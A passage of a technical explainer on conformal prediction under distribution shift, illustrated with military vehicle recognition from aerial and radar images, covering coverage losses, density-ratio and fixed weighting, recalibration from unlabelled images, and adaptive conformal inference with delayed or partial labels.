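Knowledge of the situation can sometimes support a rough judgement of how similar scores are. For example, images taken an hour apart by one aircraft over one road probably have similar scores. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* concludes that when a new case is nothing like the calibration data, neither the paper's own bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

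### Measured losses

Tests on labelled images show that the losses can be large. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, calibrated prediction sets on one collection and measured coverage on another before trying to repair the threshold. The target was 90 per cent each time:

| Calibration images | Test images | Score | Coverage in test |
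|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | APS | 64% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | Regularised APS | 38% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | One minus class score | 38% |
| Living-17, some animal breeds | Living-17, other breeds | APS | 68% |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Going from photographs to sketches is a drastic change, perhaps more drastic than a change of season. Coverage still fell by 22 points in the Living-17 test, which is closer to an ordinary target recognition problem. The images were labelled by species, and the test images showed breeds that were absent from the calibration images, much as the label "truck" might cover models that were absent from the test range.

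The bound also implies that if coverage falls from 90 to 38 per cent, the distance between the two score distributions is at least about 52 points. The earlier limit on actions against protected objects would rise with the miss rate, from 10 in every hundred detections to as many as 62.

Yilmaz and Heckel observe that methods with smaller sets tend to lose more coverage. The blurred image in the earlier comparison of scores suggests why. Its prediction set contained one label when the score was one minus the class score, two with regularised APS and three with APS.

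All three methods can reach 90 per cent coverage on the calibration source, where blurred images may be rare. If a shift makes most images blurred, the class scores flatten and APS lists more labels, but the plain score, with its fixed cutoff, does not. The penalty in regularised APS also limits how many labels it adds. The method with the shortest lists on the test range could therefore be the one that loses the most coverage elsewhere, which is a risk for an engineer who chooses by list length.

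Carefully repeating the original collection conditions may not preserve exchangeability. Yilmaz and Heckel cite ImageNetV2, a test set collected by the same procedure as the original ImageNet. Every classifier considered was still notably less accurate on it. A second visit to the same test range, with the same radar and instructions, may likewise produce images that are not exchangeable with those from the first.

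### Set size as an alarm

If unfamiliar images always produced larger prediction sets, operators could be warned of them without needing true labels. Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024) of the German Aerospace Center tested this idea in *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, as a check that needs little computation and could run onboard a satellite.

They used EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use and land cover. They trained each network on 21,600 images and calibrated APS on 3,120. Then they added three kinds of sensor noise at five levels of severity. With a 95 per cent coverage target and Gaussian noise, the average number of labels per set for three of the networks was:

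| Noise severity | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 4.44 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 6.28 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7.17 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 7.67 | 0.96 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 7.68 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

An increase in set length would have revealed the noise for ResNet50, whose sets more than tripled in length at the mildest noise level. InceptionV3's sets became slightly shorter as the noise grew, and DenseNet161's hardly changed except at severity 4. Bhattacharjee and Jung describe these two networks as overconfident because they kept giving one class a very high score regardless of the noise.

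The average set size of 0.96 suggests that InceptionV3 was nearly certain about every image. When a network gives one label a score of almost 1, APS with random tie-breaking drops that label only if a random number between zero and one exceeds the threshold, so the average set size equals the threshold. InceptionV3's average was 0.956 or 0.957 at the three highest severities of all three kinds of noise.

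Bhattacharjee and Jung report set sizes but not coverage, so their experiment does not show how often the sets were wrong. In the worst case, noise would remove all information about the class. If the ten classes were equally common, ResNet50's sets, which average 7.68 labels, would then still contain the right label about 77 per cent of the time by chance. InceptionV3's sets would contain it about 10 per cent of the time, and because almost all of them hold a single label, they would look confident to an operator.

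Set size is an unreliable sign of falling coverage because it depends only on the class scores, whereas coverage also depends on the object's true class. If a bus under netting and a real tank produce the same class scores, they get the same set. Sets will grow if a shift in the data spreads the scores over more classes, but not if it makes the recogniser give a high score to a single wrong class.

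Longer lists can also be a false alarm. A foggy day may produce more difficult images than average without any change in the source, if the calibration set included foggy days in the right proportion. List length also does not always increase with the severity of the problem. Under shot noise, which comes from random variation in the amount of light reaching the sensor, ResNet50's average fell from 7.86 labels at severity 4 to 6.73 at severity 5. Bhattacharjee and Jung also looked at empty sets, but the number of empty sets varied too little with the noise to be useful.

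They recommend choosing an uncertain network over an overconfident one when set size is used as the alarm. That is sensible for the sensor noise they tested, but a network that becomes uncertain under noise may still be confident about a vehicle disguised as something else. Sequential tests of exchangeability are a more formal way to detect a change, but a test that uses only the recogniser's outputs cannot detect a change that leaves those outputs the same.

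## Repair by weighting the calibration data

A threshold calibrated mostly on grassland images can be too low for desert images. If the calibration set contains some desert images, an engineer can give them more weight when computing the threshold, so that the weighted set resembles the images encountered in use. The two main ways to choose the weights are to calculate them from the images or to fix them in advance based on where and when each image was taken.

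### Weighting by the density ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weighted each calibration case by its density ratio, which is how much more likely its input is in use than in the calibration data. Suppose desert makes up 20 per cent of the calibration source and 50 per cent of the images in use, and images of each terrain look alike in both places. A desert image then has a ratio of 0.50/0.20, or 2.5, and a grassland image has a ratio of 0.50/0.80, or 0.625. The method has five steps:

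1. Estimate the density ratio of every calibration image and of the new image.
2. Compute each calibration image's nonconformity score under its true label, and give the score a weight equal to the ratio.
3. Reserve the new image's own weight for an infinitely high score, because its true score is unknown.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to one.
5. Add up the weights from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches 1 − α. If no calibration score reaches it, the set lists every label.

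The table shows these steps applied to ten invented calibration images and a new desert image. The weights total 12.5, so each desert image has 20 per cent of the total weight (2.5/12.5) and each grassland image has 5 per cent.

| Score | Terrain | Share of weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Grassland | 5% | 5% |
| 0.08 | Grassland | 5% | 10% |
| 0.11 | Grassland | 5% | 15% |
| 0.17 | Grassland | 5% | 20% |
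| 0.24 | Grassland | 5% | 25% |
| 0.33 | Grassland | 5% | 30% |
| 0.44 | Desert | 20% | 50% |
| 0.51 | Grassland | 5% | 55% |
| 0.58 | Grassland | 5% | 60% |
| 0.71 | Desert | 20% | 80% |
| Reserved for the new image | Desert | 20% | 100% |

With a miss rate of 0.25, the running total must reach 75 per cent, so the threshold is 0.71. Without weights, the threshold would be the ninth score, 0.58. If the new image has the same scores as the running example (0.52 for tank and 0.63 for truck), weighting changes its prediction set from {tank} to {tank, truck}.

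The threshold also depends on the new image. With a miss rate of 0.10, the running total of the weights must reach 90 per cent. For a desert image it stops at 80 per cent, so the prediction set includes every label. A new grassland image receives only about 6 per cent of the weight, so the total can reach 90 per cent, and the threshold is 0.71.

The weights replace the third line of the coverage proof. Suppose somebody knows all eleven cases but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each case has a one in eleven chance of being the new one, but under the assumed shift, a desert case is four times as likely to be new as a grassland case. Each case's chance equals its share of the total weight, so the new score is at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α. Tibshirani and colleagues call such data "weighted exchangeable". They could not give a useful upper limit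 on coverage without further conditions, because a single case may have a large share of the weight.

The engineer seldom knows the ratio and has to estimate it. One way is to train a second classifier to distinguish calibration images from unlabelled field images. If it gives an image probability p of coming from the field, the weight is p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of images from both sources, the correct probabilities are about 0.71 for desert images and 0.38 for grassland images, which reproduce the weights of 2.5 and 0.625. Unequal numbers of images would multiply every weight by the same constant, which cancels in step 4.

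Tibshirani and colleagues tested this weighting on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five input variables. They created a shift by drawing some test cases more often than others according to a known formula. The target coverage was 90 per cent. Without weights, average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data fell to 82.2 per cent. Weighting raised it to 90.8 per cent with the true ratios and 91.0 per cent with ratios estimated by either of two classifiers.

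Five variables are far fewer than the pixels in an image. But Tibshirani and colleagues note that if the shift comes from one simple variable, the ratio for that variable is enough. The worked example relies on this when it weights for terrain alone. Those weights would be wrong if the desert where the system is used were rockier than the desert on the test range.

When class frequencies change, each calibration example gets a weight equal to its class's frequency in the new place divided by its frequency in the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). On the road near the field hospital, ambulances rise from 2 to 20 per cent of the traffic, so an ambulance would get a weight of 10. This method requires knowing or estimating the new frequencies, whereas using a separate threshold for each class does not.

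### New camouflage and decoys

Density-ratio weights assume a covariate shift, in which the probability of each label given the image stays the same. A changed mix of terrain can satisfy this, but a new camouflage pattern probably does not. If crews cover their tanks with netting that looks like scrub, many images that look like scrub will show tanks, whereas nearly all such images in the calibration data showed scrub and had the label "other". If these images also become more common, weighting gives the calibration images of scrub more influence. Their scores are low because the recogniser classified them correctly, so the threshold can fall when it should rise to maintain coverage.

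Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) point out in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that density-ratio weights are not generally enough to restore coverage when the images of a class change in appearance.

An inflatable decoy breaks the same assumption without changing the images. Suppose that 98 of every 100 images with a certain appearance showed real tanks during calibration, but 40 of every 100 now show decoys, whose correct label is "other". If the recogniser gives all these images the set {tank}, coverage among them falls from 98 to 60 per cent. If images that look like tanks are no more common than before, every density ratio is one, so weighting has no effect.

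The assumption also concerns how the field images are produced. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains that the standard method requires the distribution in use to be fixed beforehand and not depend on which calibration cases were drawn. An opponent who learns where the recogniser did badly in calibration and moves vehicles there violates this requirement.

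### Missing conditions, bad ratios and heavy weights

Even under a true covariate shift, weighting cannot make up for conditions missing from the calibration data. If the calibration source never produces desert images, the ratio for a new desert image is infinite, so the reserved weight makes up the entire total and the set includes every label. That set is at least safe, but software that omits the reserved weight would apply a threshold based on grassland images.

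Yilmaz and Heckel tested weighting on infographics, using a collection of images in six styles. Density-ratio weights restored coverage when the labelled calibration data included all six styles. When the data contained only photographs, the weights did slightly worse than Yilmaz and Heckel's own method for unlabelled images.

A poorly estimated ratio causes problems even when both sources contain the same conditions. Two collections of images usually differ in many small ways, such as sensor noise, and a powerful classifier may separate them almost perfectly. Its probabilities are then close to zero or one and poorly reflect how common each kind of image is. In the aerofoil test, one of the two classifiers gave about 2 per cent of cases a probability of exactly one, and so an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so no weight could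 exceed 99.

Very uneven weights leave few cases to determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where the sums run over the weights of the calibration cases. For the ten images above, Σw is 10 and Σw² is 15.625, so the effective size is 100/15.625, or 6.4. If 999 images have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, the effective size is only about 112.

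If 20 of 1,000 calibration images show desert but 80 per cent of mission images do, each desert image gets a weight of 40 and each grassland image about 0.2. The effective sample size is then about 31. For a miss rate of 0.10, the long-run coverage of a threshold from 31 equally weighted images has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 images. Each desert image also carries 4 per cent of the calibration weight, so one or two labelling errors could move the threshold far.

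The rule of thumb worked well in the aerofoil test. Tibshirani and colleagues ran the ordinary method on unshifted test cases, using only as many calibration cases as the rule gave. Its coverage varied between splits of the data almost exactly as much as the weighted method's did.

### Weights fixed in advance

Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani proposed a different kind of weight in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. Before seeing the data, the engineer gives each calibration case a weight between zero and one, with higher weights for cases more likely to resemble the new case. Last week's images might get weights close to one, and last year's might get weights close to zero. The new case always has a weight of one. The threshold is again a weighted quantile, and *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) gives the rule for sets of labels.

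The coverage guarantee has a deduction:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (Σ wᵢdᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the swap distance for case i, defined as in the earlier unweighted bound. Setting every weight to one in this formula gives that earlier bound. Giving a dissimilar case a low weight reduces the possible loss.

In the earlier slow-drift example, the bound allowed a loss of 10 points with 1,000 equally weighted images. If each image instead has 0.99 times the weight of the next, the possible loss falls to at most 2 points, but the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 199. A factor of 0.90 would reduce the possible loss to 0.2 points, but the new image would then hold about 10 per cent of the total weight, so a miss rate below 0.10 would require listing every label.

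After a sudden change, such as the first snow, the old images may have nothing in common with the new ones. With a factor of 0.99, the bound allows a loss of about 37 points after 100 labelled images from the new conditions, and about 5 points after 300.

Barber and her co-authors tested weights with this factor on predictions of numbers, where the method produces ranges. They also tried refitting the model with more emphasis on recent cases. The target was 90 per cent:

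| Data | No weights | Fixed weights | Fixed weights and refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Simulated, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulated, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity transfers between two Australian states | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

In the test with sudden changes, the weights alone made the ranges 14 per cent wider on average. Using the weights and also refitting the model made them 31 per cent narrower than with no weights. A team that obtains recent labelled images should therefore consider retraining the recogniser on some of them as well as adjusting the threshold. In these tests the true value was available after every prediction, but it seldom is when a drone photographs a vehicle and flies on.

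The weights need not depend on time. A test on American election results gave more weight to counties whose population four years earlier had resembled that of the new county. The strength of this preference was set to give an effective sample size of 100. An engineer could similarly weight images by season, viewing angle or distance from the mission area, provided these are known before calibration.

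Density-ratio weights give full coverage under a covariate shift of any size if the ratios are correct. Fixed weights can be used under any kind of shift, including changed label probabilities, but the guarantee weakens by an amount that usually can't be measured. If there is no shift, fixed weights keep the full guarantee, whereas badly estimated ratios can lose it. Fixed weights help with new camouflage only if some of the labelled images already show it.

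### Recalibrating with unlabelled field images

A drone can collect thousands of field images before anyone labels them. Several methods use such unlabeled images to adjust the threshold without estimating a density ratio.

Yilmaz and Heckel measure the recogniser's confidence on each image by its highest class score. Suppose the target miss rate is 0.10, and 10 per cent of field images have a highest score below 0.35. If only 3 per cent of calibration images score that low, the field images are harder, and the method recalibrates on the calibration images with a target miss rate of 0.03.

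A second estimate is based on the most confident images. If 10 per cent of calibration images have a top score of at least 0.98 but only 5 per cent of field images do, the estimated miss rate is 0.05. The method uses the smaller of the two estimates.

This assumes that the recogniser's confidence falls as its reliability does. Yilmaz and Heckel proved that the first estimate works in a simple model with two classes and two features, where one feature becomes less reliable. They state that, in general, no method can guarantee coverage from unlabelled images. In their tests on ImageNet variants and on animal breeds absent from calibration, the method recovered much of the lost coverage, and in some cases nearly all of it. But the second estimate did not improve coverage on the infographics, and they suggest this was because the network was highly confident about every image.

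Correia and Louizos use the scores of all the labels instead of only the top one. In the running example, the true label's score must be 0.52, 0.63, 0.90 or 0.95, so it lies between 0.52 and 0.95. The lowest and highest scores for every field image give a lowest and a highest possible distribution for the true-label scores. Correia and Louizos then choose weights for the calibration cases that minimise an upper limit on the coverage error, averaged over all miss rates. They measure the distance between distributions with optimal transport, which is based on how far the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

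The method makes no assumption about the type of shift, but the two extremes can be far apart, which makes the limit loose. A second version uses narrower extremes. One uses the score of a label drawn according to the recogniser's own probabilities, and the other uses the score of a label drawn at random. In the experiments, the true distribution usually lay between these two, but this is not guaranteed.

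Correia and Louizos used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new source. They tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras and on ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions such as noise and fog. The target was 90 per cent, and the table shows coverage and the average number of labels per set:

| Method | Wildlife cameras | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
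|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6%, 24 labels | 78.7%, 3 labels | 29.8%, 3 labels |
| Estimated density ratios | 80.3%, 26 labels | 84.0%, 5 labels | 48.2%, 29 labels |
| Optimal transport, widest extremes | 85.2%, 38 labels | 92.7%, 18 labels | 74.7%, 151 labels |
| Optimal transport, narrower extremes | 88.2%, 46 labels | 94.8%, 29 labels | 84.0%, 266 labels |
| Best possible threshold | 90.0%, 52 labels | 89.8%, 11 labels | 89.7%, 339 labels |

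Under severe corruption, both versions came much closer to the target than estimated density ratios did. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 12 to 15 percentage points, so coverage under a particular corruption could be far from an average of 84 per cent. Under mild corruption, the narrower extremes produced sets almost three times as large as necessary. Correia and Louizos warn that the correction can give worse coverage than the original calibration when there is little or no shift, and they advise checking for a shift first.

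The last row also shows the limit of any correction to the threshold. Under severe corruption, the sets had to contain an average of 339 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels to reach the target, even with the best threshold, because recalibration can restore coverage but cannot recover information that the recogniser failed to extract from the image.

Pseudo-calibration treats the recogniser's own answers as true labels. Siahkali and colleagues, partly funded by the US Army Research Office, designed it for changes in how each class looks, so it is more relevant to camouflage than density-ratio weighting is. They assume that class frequencies stay the same and that the images of each class change by a limited amount.

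In the simplest version, the recogniser labels the field images and the engineer calibrates on those labels. The calibration scores are too low because each label is the recogniser's own top choice. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use, every set is empty or contains only the top label, so coverage cannot exceed the recogniser's accuracy. The guaranteed coverage is the target minus a measure of the recogniser's loss on field images, and this measure is at least the recogniser's error rate. With an 80 per cent target and a 40 per cent error rate, the guaranteed coverage is at most 40 per cent.

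A second version gives a random label to each image on which the recogniser is uncertain. This raises the threshold, because a random label usually has a high score. The engineer uses labelled images from the original source to choose how uncertain an image must be before its label becomes random. Siahkali and colleagues tested both versions on small images to which they had added noise and a change of appearance, with a target of 80 per cent:

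| Images and strength of noise | Original calibration | Recogniser's labels | Partly random labels | Labelled field images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, weak | 76%, 0.9 labels | 70%, 0.8 labels | 90%, 1.5 labels | 80%, 1.0 labels |
| Objects, medium | 52%, 0.9 labels | 49%, 0.8 labels | 91%, 3.8 labels | 80%, 2.3 labels |
| Objects, strong | 30%, 0.8 labels | 29%, 0.8 labels | 78%, 4.8 labels | 80%, 5.1 labels |
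| Handwritten digits, strong | 24%, 0.4 labels | 33%, 0.8 labels | 53%, 2.3 labels | 80%, 5.5 labels |

On the objects, weighting the calibration data with the recogniser's labels gave slightly worse results than leaving it unweighted. Partly random labels gave far better results, but coverage ranged from 53 to 91 per cent. Without labelled field images, a user could not tell whether the sets were larger than necessary or omitted the true label nearly half the time.

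Because these methods rely on unlabelled field images, none of them can detect decoys that leave the mix of images unchanged.

### Using a few labelled field images

A small number of labelled field images can help more than a large number of unlabelled ones. If they are a random sample of what the recogniser will meet, the engineer can calibrate on them in the ordinary way and the full guarantee holds again, even if decoys are present. With 50 images and a miss rate of 0.10, the long-run coverage varies from one calibration sample to another with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. But an old recogniser may still give short, wrong sets to unfamiliar images and unnecessarily long sets to familiar ones.

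Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) address this in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* by training a second model, the audit model, to predict whether the recogniser's answer is right. They split the labelled field cases at random into two parts and train the audit model on the first. Its inputs can include the image, the recogniser's class scores and a measure of how far the image is from the training data. They then combine the two models' outputs and calibrate on the second part.

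Suppose a recogniser with two classes gives 0.95 to "tank" and 0.05 to "other", but the audit model estimates only a 60 per cent chance that "tank" is right. The combined scores are 0.60 for "tank" and 0.40 for "other", so the prediction set is more likely to contain both labels.

The method assumes that the labelled field cases are exchangeable with the new ones, but it assumes nothing about the type of shift. Average coverage is then at least 1 − α, even if the audit model is poor. Zhou and colleagues report that the method covers difficult cases substantially better than existing methods, though its sets are sometimes larger. Another version groups images by the audit model's estimate and guarantees coverage within each group, using the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès described earlier.

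In target recognition, it is hard to get a random sample with reliable labels. Analysts can most easily confirm the identity of vehicles in the open, but a calibration set of only those vehicles would not be exchangeable with the hidden ones. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer images for setting the threshold. If 60 labelled images are divided equally, only 30 remain for calibration, which is too few to guarantee a miss rate below about 0.03 without listing every label.

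### Sets for the worst case

An engineer with no field images can choose the largest shift the system should withstand and make the sets large enough for the worst case within that limit. For example, under the unweighted bound, calibrating with a miss rate of 0.05 guarantees 90 per cent coverage in use if the total variation distance between the two distributions of true-label scores is at most 5 points. In the earlier example with 19 calibration images, this would raise the threshold from 0.71 to 0.86.

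Yilmaz and Heckel describe two other ways researchers have defined the limit. Cauchois and colleagues (2020) limit a statistical measure of how much the new source differs from the old one, and Gendler and colleagues (2022) limit how much an attacker can change the pixels.

The sets are larger even when no shift occurs. In the aerial photograph test described earlier, raising the target from 80 to 90 per cent, which would guard against a distance of 10 points, added more than half a label to the average plain-score set. Yilmaz and Heckel object that worst-case sets tend to be much too large under milder shifts. They also doubt that mathematical limits of this kind accurately describe natural changes such as the difference between two collections of photographs gathered by the same procedure.

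Such a limit can protect against only a small total variation distance. At a 90 per cent target, a distance of 10 points equals the entire allowed miss rate, so only sets that include every label can guarantee that coverage under every such shift. The change of animal breeds reduced coverage by 22 points, so the distance in that test must have been at least about twice what this method could allow for.

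## Repair by updating the threshold during use

A threshold computed before a mission depends on what the engineer knew about the shift at the time. If the true labels of some vehicles become known during use, the system can instead adjust the threshold according to whether its prediction sets contained those labels. This requires no assumption about the kind of shift, but the labels are hard to get for military targets.

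### The updating rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed miss rate α with a working miss rate αₜ that changes after every labelled case. Their rule, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set for case t omitted the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small positive step size. The threshold for each case comes from the calibration scores as usual, with αₜ in place of α. If α is 0.10, a miss lowers the working miss rate by 0.9γ and a hit raises it by 0.1γ, so nine hits cancel one miss. ACI works with any nonconformity score, including one minus the class score from the running example.

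Suppose a system uses the 19 calibration scores from the running example, a target miss rate of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, which is large enough to show an effect within ten encounters. Snow begins to fall before the third encounter:

| Encounter | Working miss rate | Threshold | Score of true label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.71 | 0.17 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.71 | 0.44 | Hit |
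| 3 | 0.110 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.065 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Hit |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.86 | 0.91 | Miss |
| 6 | 0.025 | None | 0.83 | Hit |
| 7 | 0.030 | None | 0.95 | Hit |
| 8 | 0.035 | None | 0.62 | Hit |
| 9 | 0.040 | None | 0.90 | Hit |
| 10 | 0.045 | None | 0.74 | Hit |

A fixed threshold of 0.71 would have missed seven of the ten true labels, while ACI missed two. However, ACI's last five sets listed every label, because 19 calibration images are too few to compute a threshold for a miss rate below 0.05. After the tenth encounter, the working miss rate returned to 0.050 and the threshold to 0.86. Adding the newly labelled snowy images to the calibration set would give the system higher scores to choose a threshold from.

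### Why the long-run average is right

The proof adds up the updates and does not use exchangeability or any other assumption about the data:

1. Over T labelled cases, the updates add up to αT₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).
2. The working miss rate cannot fall below −γ. Once it is negative, the set lists every label, so a miss is impossible and the next update raises it. One step is never larger than γ.
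3. For the same reason it cannot rise above 1 + γ. Once it is above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the next update lowers it.
4. Rearranging line 1 shows that the average miss rate differs from α by (α₁ − αT₊₁)/(γT). Since αT₊₁ lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the size of this difference is at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T. Guaranteeing an average miss rate within 9 percentage points of the target takes about 1,000 labelled encounters, and guaranteeing one within 1 point takes 9,100.

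The two directions are not equally uncertain. The figure of 91 comes from the possibility that the sets miss too seldom. For too many misses, line 4 gives a limit of (α₁ + γ)/(γT), or 11/T. In other words, the system can never have made more than 11 misses beyond the 10 per cent allowance since it started, so the miss rate after 1,000 labelled encounters is at most 11.1 per cent. A larger step size tightens both limits:

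| Step size | Largest difference from target after 1,000 cases | Most misses above the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 21 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 points | 11 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 3 |

But a large step also makes the sets erratic. With a step size of 0.05, two misses in a row lower the working miss rate from 0.10 to 0.01. At that rate, every set lists all the labels if there are fewer than 99 calibration images.

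### What the average leaves open

The result concerns a completed sequence of cases and does not give the probability that the next set will miss the true label. After a long easy period, the next set may be far too small. Suppose the calibration set is large and the first 900 vehicles are so easy that every set contains the true label. With a step size of 0.01, the working miss rate climbs from 0.10 to 1. If conditions then change, the system can miss 112 times in a row before its sets list every label. The miss rate over all 1,012 vehicles would be 11.1 per cent, which is within the bound.

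An engineer can prevent such long runs by capping the working miss rate at 0.10, which limits consecutive misses to 12. The cap makes some sets larger than necessary, but the limit on excess misses still holds because lowering the working miss rate never adds to the allowance. Misses can also come first and be balanced later, as in the trace, where five sets containing every label brought down the miss rate after the snow began.

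A system can even meet the long-run average without using the image. The earlier example without a recogniser, which lists all four labels nine times in ten and none otherwise, would do so in any weather and against any opponent. ACI behaves similarly if its score ignores the image. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the long-run result for a close relative of ACI with any bounded score, including one that assigns 0.5 to every label of every image. With that score, about nine sets in ten contain all the labels and the rest contain none.

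The average also pools all labelled cases, so coverage can still be poor for ambulances or for single-label sets. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) shows this problem for ACI-type methods that predict ranges of electricity prices. When an analyst looks only at the ranges that follow a low price, the share that miss the actual price is well above the target.

Gibbs and Candès do prove a result about individual cases, but it requires a model of how conditions change. They assume that a hidden state, such as the weather, follows a stable random process, and that each state has an ideal working miss rate that would give exactly the target coverage. They then bound the average squared gap between the actual miss probability and the target rate. In the ideal case for their formula, if the ideal working miss rate moves by an average of 0.01 percentage points per vehicle, the best step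 size is about 0.014 and the typical gap is at most about 12 percentage points, so the bound is loose for the next vehicle even when conditions drift slowly.

### Experiments with prompt labels

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on two sequences in which the true value became known soon after each prediction. In the first, they predicted the daily volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90 per cent and a step size of 0.005. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days, about two years. If misses were independent and occurred 10 per cent of the time, coverage in such a window would usually lie between about 87 and 93 per cent. ACI's coverage stayed within the variation expected from independent misses. Without updates, coverage strayed far from the target, for example with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They showed results for four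 of 12 shares, chosen because the method without updates clearly failed on them, but they report that ACI did well on all 12.

The second test replayed the 2020 American presidential election in about 3,000 counties, ordered from the east coast to Hawaii. Without updates, coverage dropped sharply when the results moved to a new time zone, while ACI kept it near 90 per cent over windows of 300 counties.

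The choice of score also affected how well ACI worked in the share price test. The main score divided each prediction error by the volatility the model had forecast, which kept the scores fairly steady. Without this division, coverage under ACI swung much further from the target. For a recogniser, a score that already accounts for range or viewing angle should similarly leave less for the updates to correct. Share prices and votes are very different from radar images, although researchers have also run ACI on robot imagery.

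### Later versions of the rule

The best step size depends on how fast conditions will change, which the engineer does not know in advance. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) describes two attempts to remove this choice. Gibbs and Candès (2024) ran several copies of ACI with different step sizes and combined their results according to how well each had done. Under some smoothness conditions, this controls coverage in every time window of a chosen length, but it introduces a small bias in the long-run average. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) used copies that are active only for limited periods, which extends the control to windows of every length.

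Quantile tracking updates the threshold directly, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. Conformal PID control, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani published in 2023, builds on this with ideas from the controllers that keep machines at a set temperature or speed. It adds a correction for the accumulated excess of misses and a forecast of the coming scores. With the forecast, it can adjust to a regular pattern, such as poorer images every evening, before the misses occur.

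Decaying steps address the opposite problem, a threshold that keeps moving when the data distribution has not changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that quantile tracking with a fixed step never settles, even on i.i.d. data, and that the chance of covering the next case keeps returning arbitrarily close to zero and to one. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the right value, provided that the distribution of scores also settles.

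Shrinking steps respond slowly to a late change, and their guarantee for arbitrary data is weaker than that of a fixed step. If scores lie between zero and one, a fixed step of 0.05 guarantees that the average miss rate over 1,000 cases is within 2.1 percentage points of the target. With a step of 0.5/t^0.6 at case t, the guaranteed margin is about 19 points.

### Labels that arrive late

All these guarantees are stated in terms of the number of labelled cases, and a target's true identity may take days to establish. Gibbs and Candès named delayed labels as an open problem in 2021. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyse ACI when every label arrives τ cases late. With a delay of 50 cases, the result for vehicle 1 changes the working miss rate for vehicle 51, and the result for vehicle 51 changes the rate for vehicle 101. The system in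 effect runs 50 separate copies of ACI, each learning from one vehicle in 50.

If all the copies start from the same value, the bound is 50 times as large. With a starting value of 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, it is 4,550/T instead of 91/T, so it falls to 9 points only after more than 50,000 vehicles. The limit on excess misses also rises from 11 to 550, which would allow up to 650 misses among the first 1,000 vehicles.

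El Halabi and Brandt also extend the result on individual cases, where the gap now depends on how much conditions change over the whole delay. If the ideal working miss rate moves by 0.5 percentage points over 50 vehicles, the limit on the typical gap is about 32 points, even with the best step size.

They therefore compare the delay with the errors' memory, meaning how long past errors remain informative. Suppose the correlation between the errors on two vehicles falls to 37 per cent when they are 20 encounters apart, perhaps because snow showers last about that long. With a delay of 40 encounters, about 14 per cent of the correlation is left when a label arrives. In simulations, the ratio of delay to memory explained performance well when the errors were correlated over time. It explained less when only the spread of the errors was correlated over time, or when conditions switched between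 distinct states.

The analysis assumes that every label arrives, and always after the same number of cases. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) allows the delay to vary up to D rounds and discards any label that takes longer. In its guarantees, the terms that depend on the step size grow by a factor of D. The paper's experiments use a delay of one round, so they don't test this extension.

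### Labels that arrive for some vehicles

Many vehicles drive away before anybody can identify them. Skipping them biases the updates if the vehicles that are easiest to classify are also the easiest to confirm. In the earlier example of 900 vehicles in the open and 100 partly hidden ones, the sets missed the true label for 20 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 5 per cent overall. If analysts later confirm the identity of 80 per cent of the vehicles in the open but only 10 per cent of the partly hidden ones, the labelled cases will contain about 19 misses in 730, or 2.6 per cent. Because this is below the 5 per cent target, ACI would start to shrink the sets as if they were too large.

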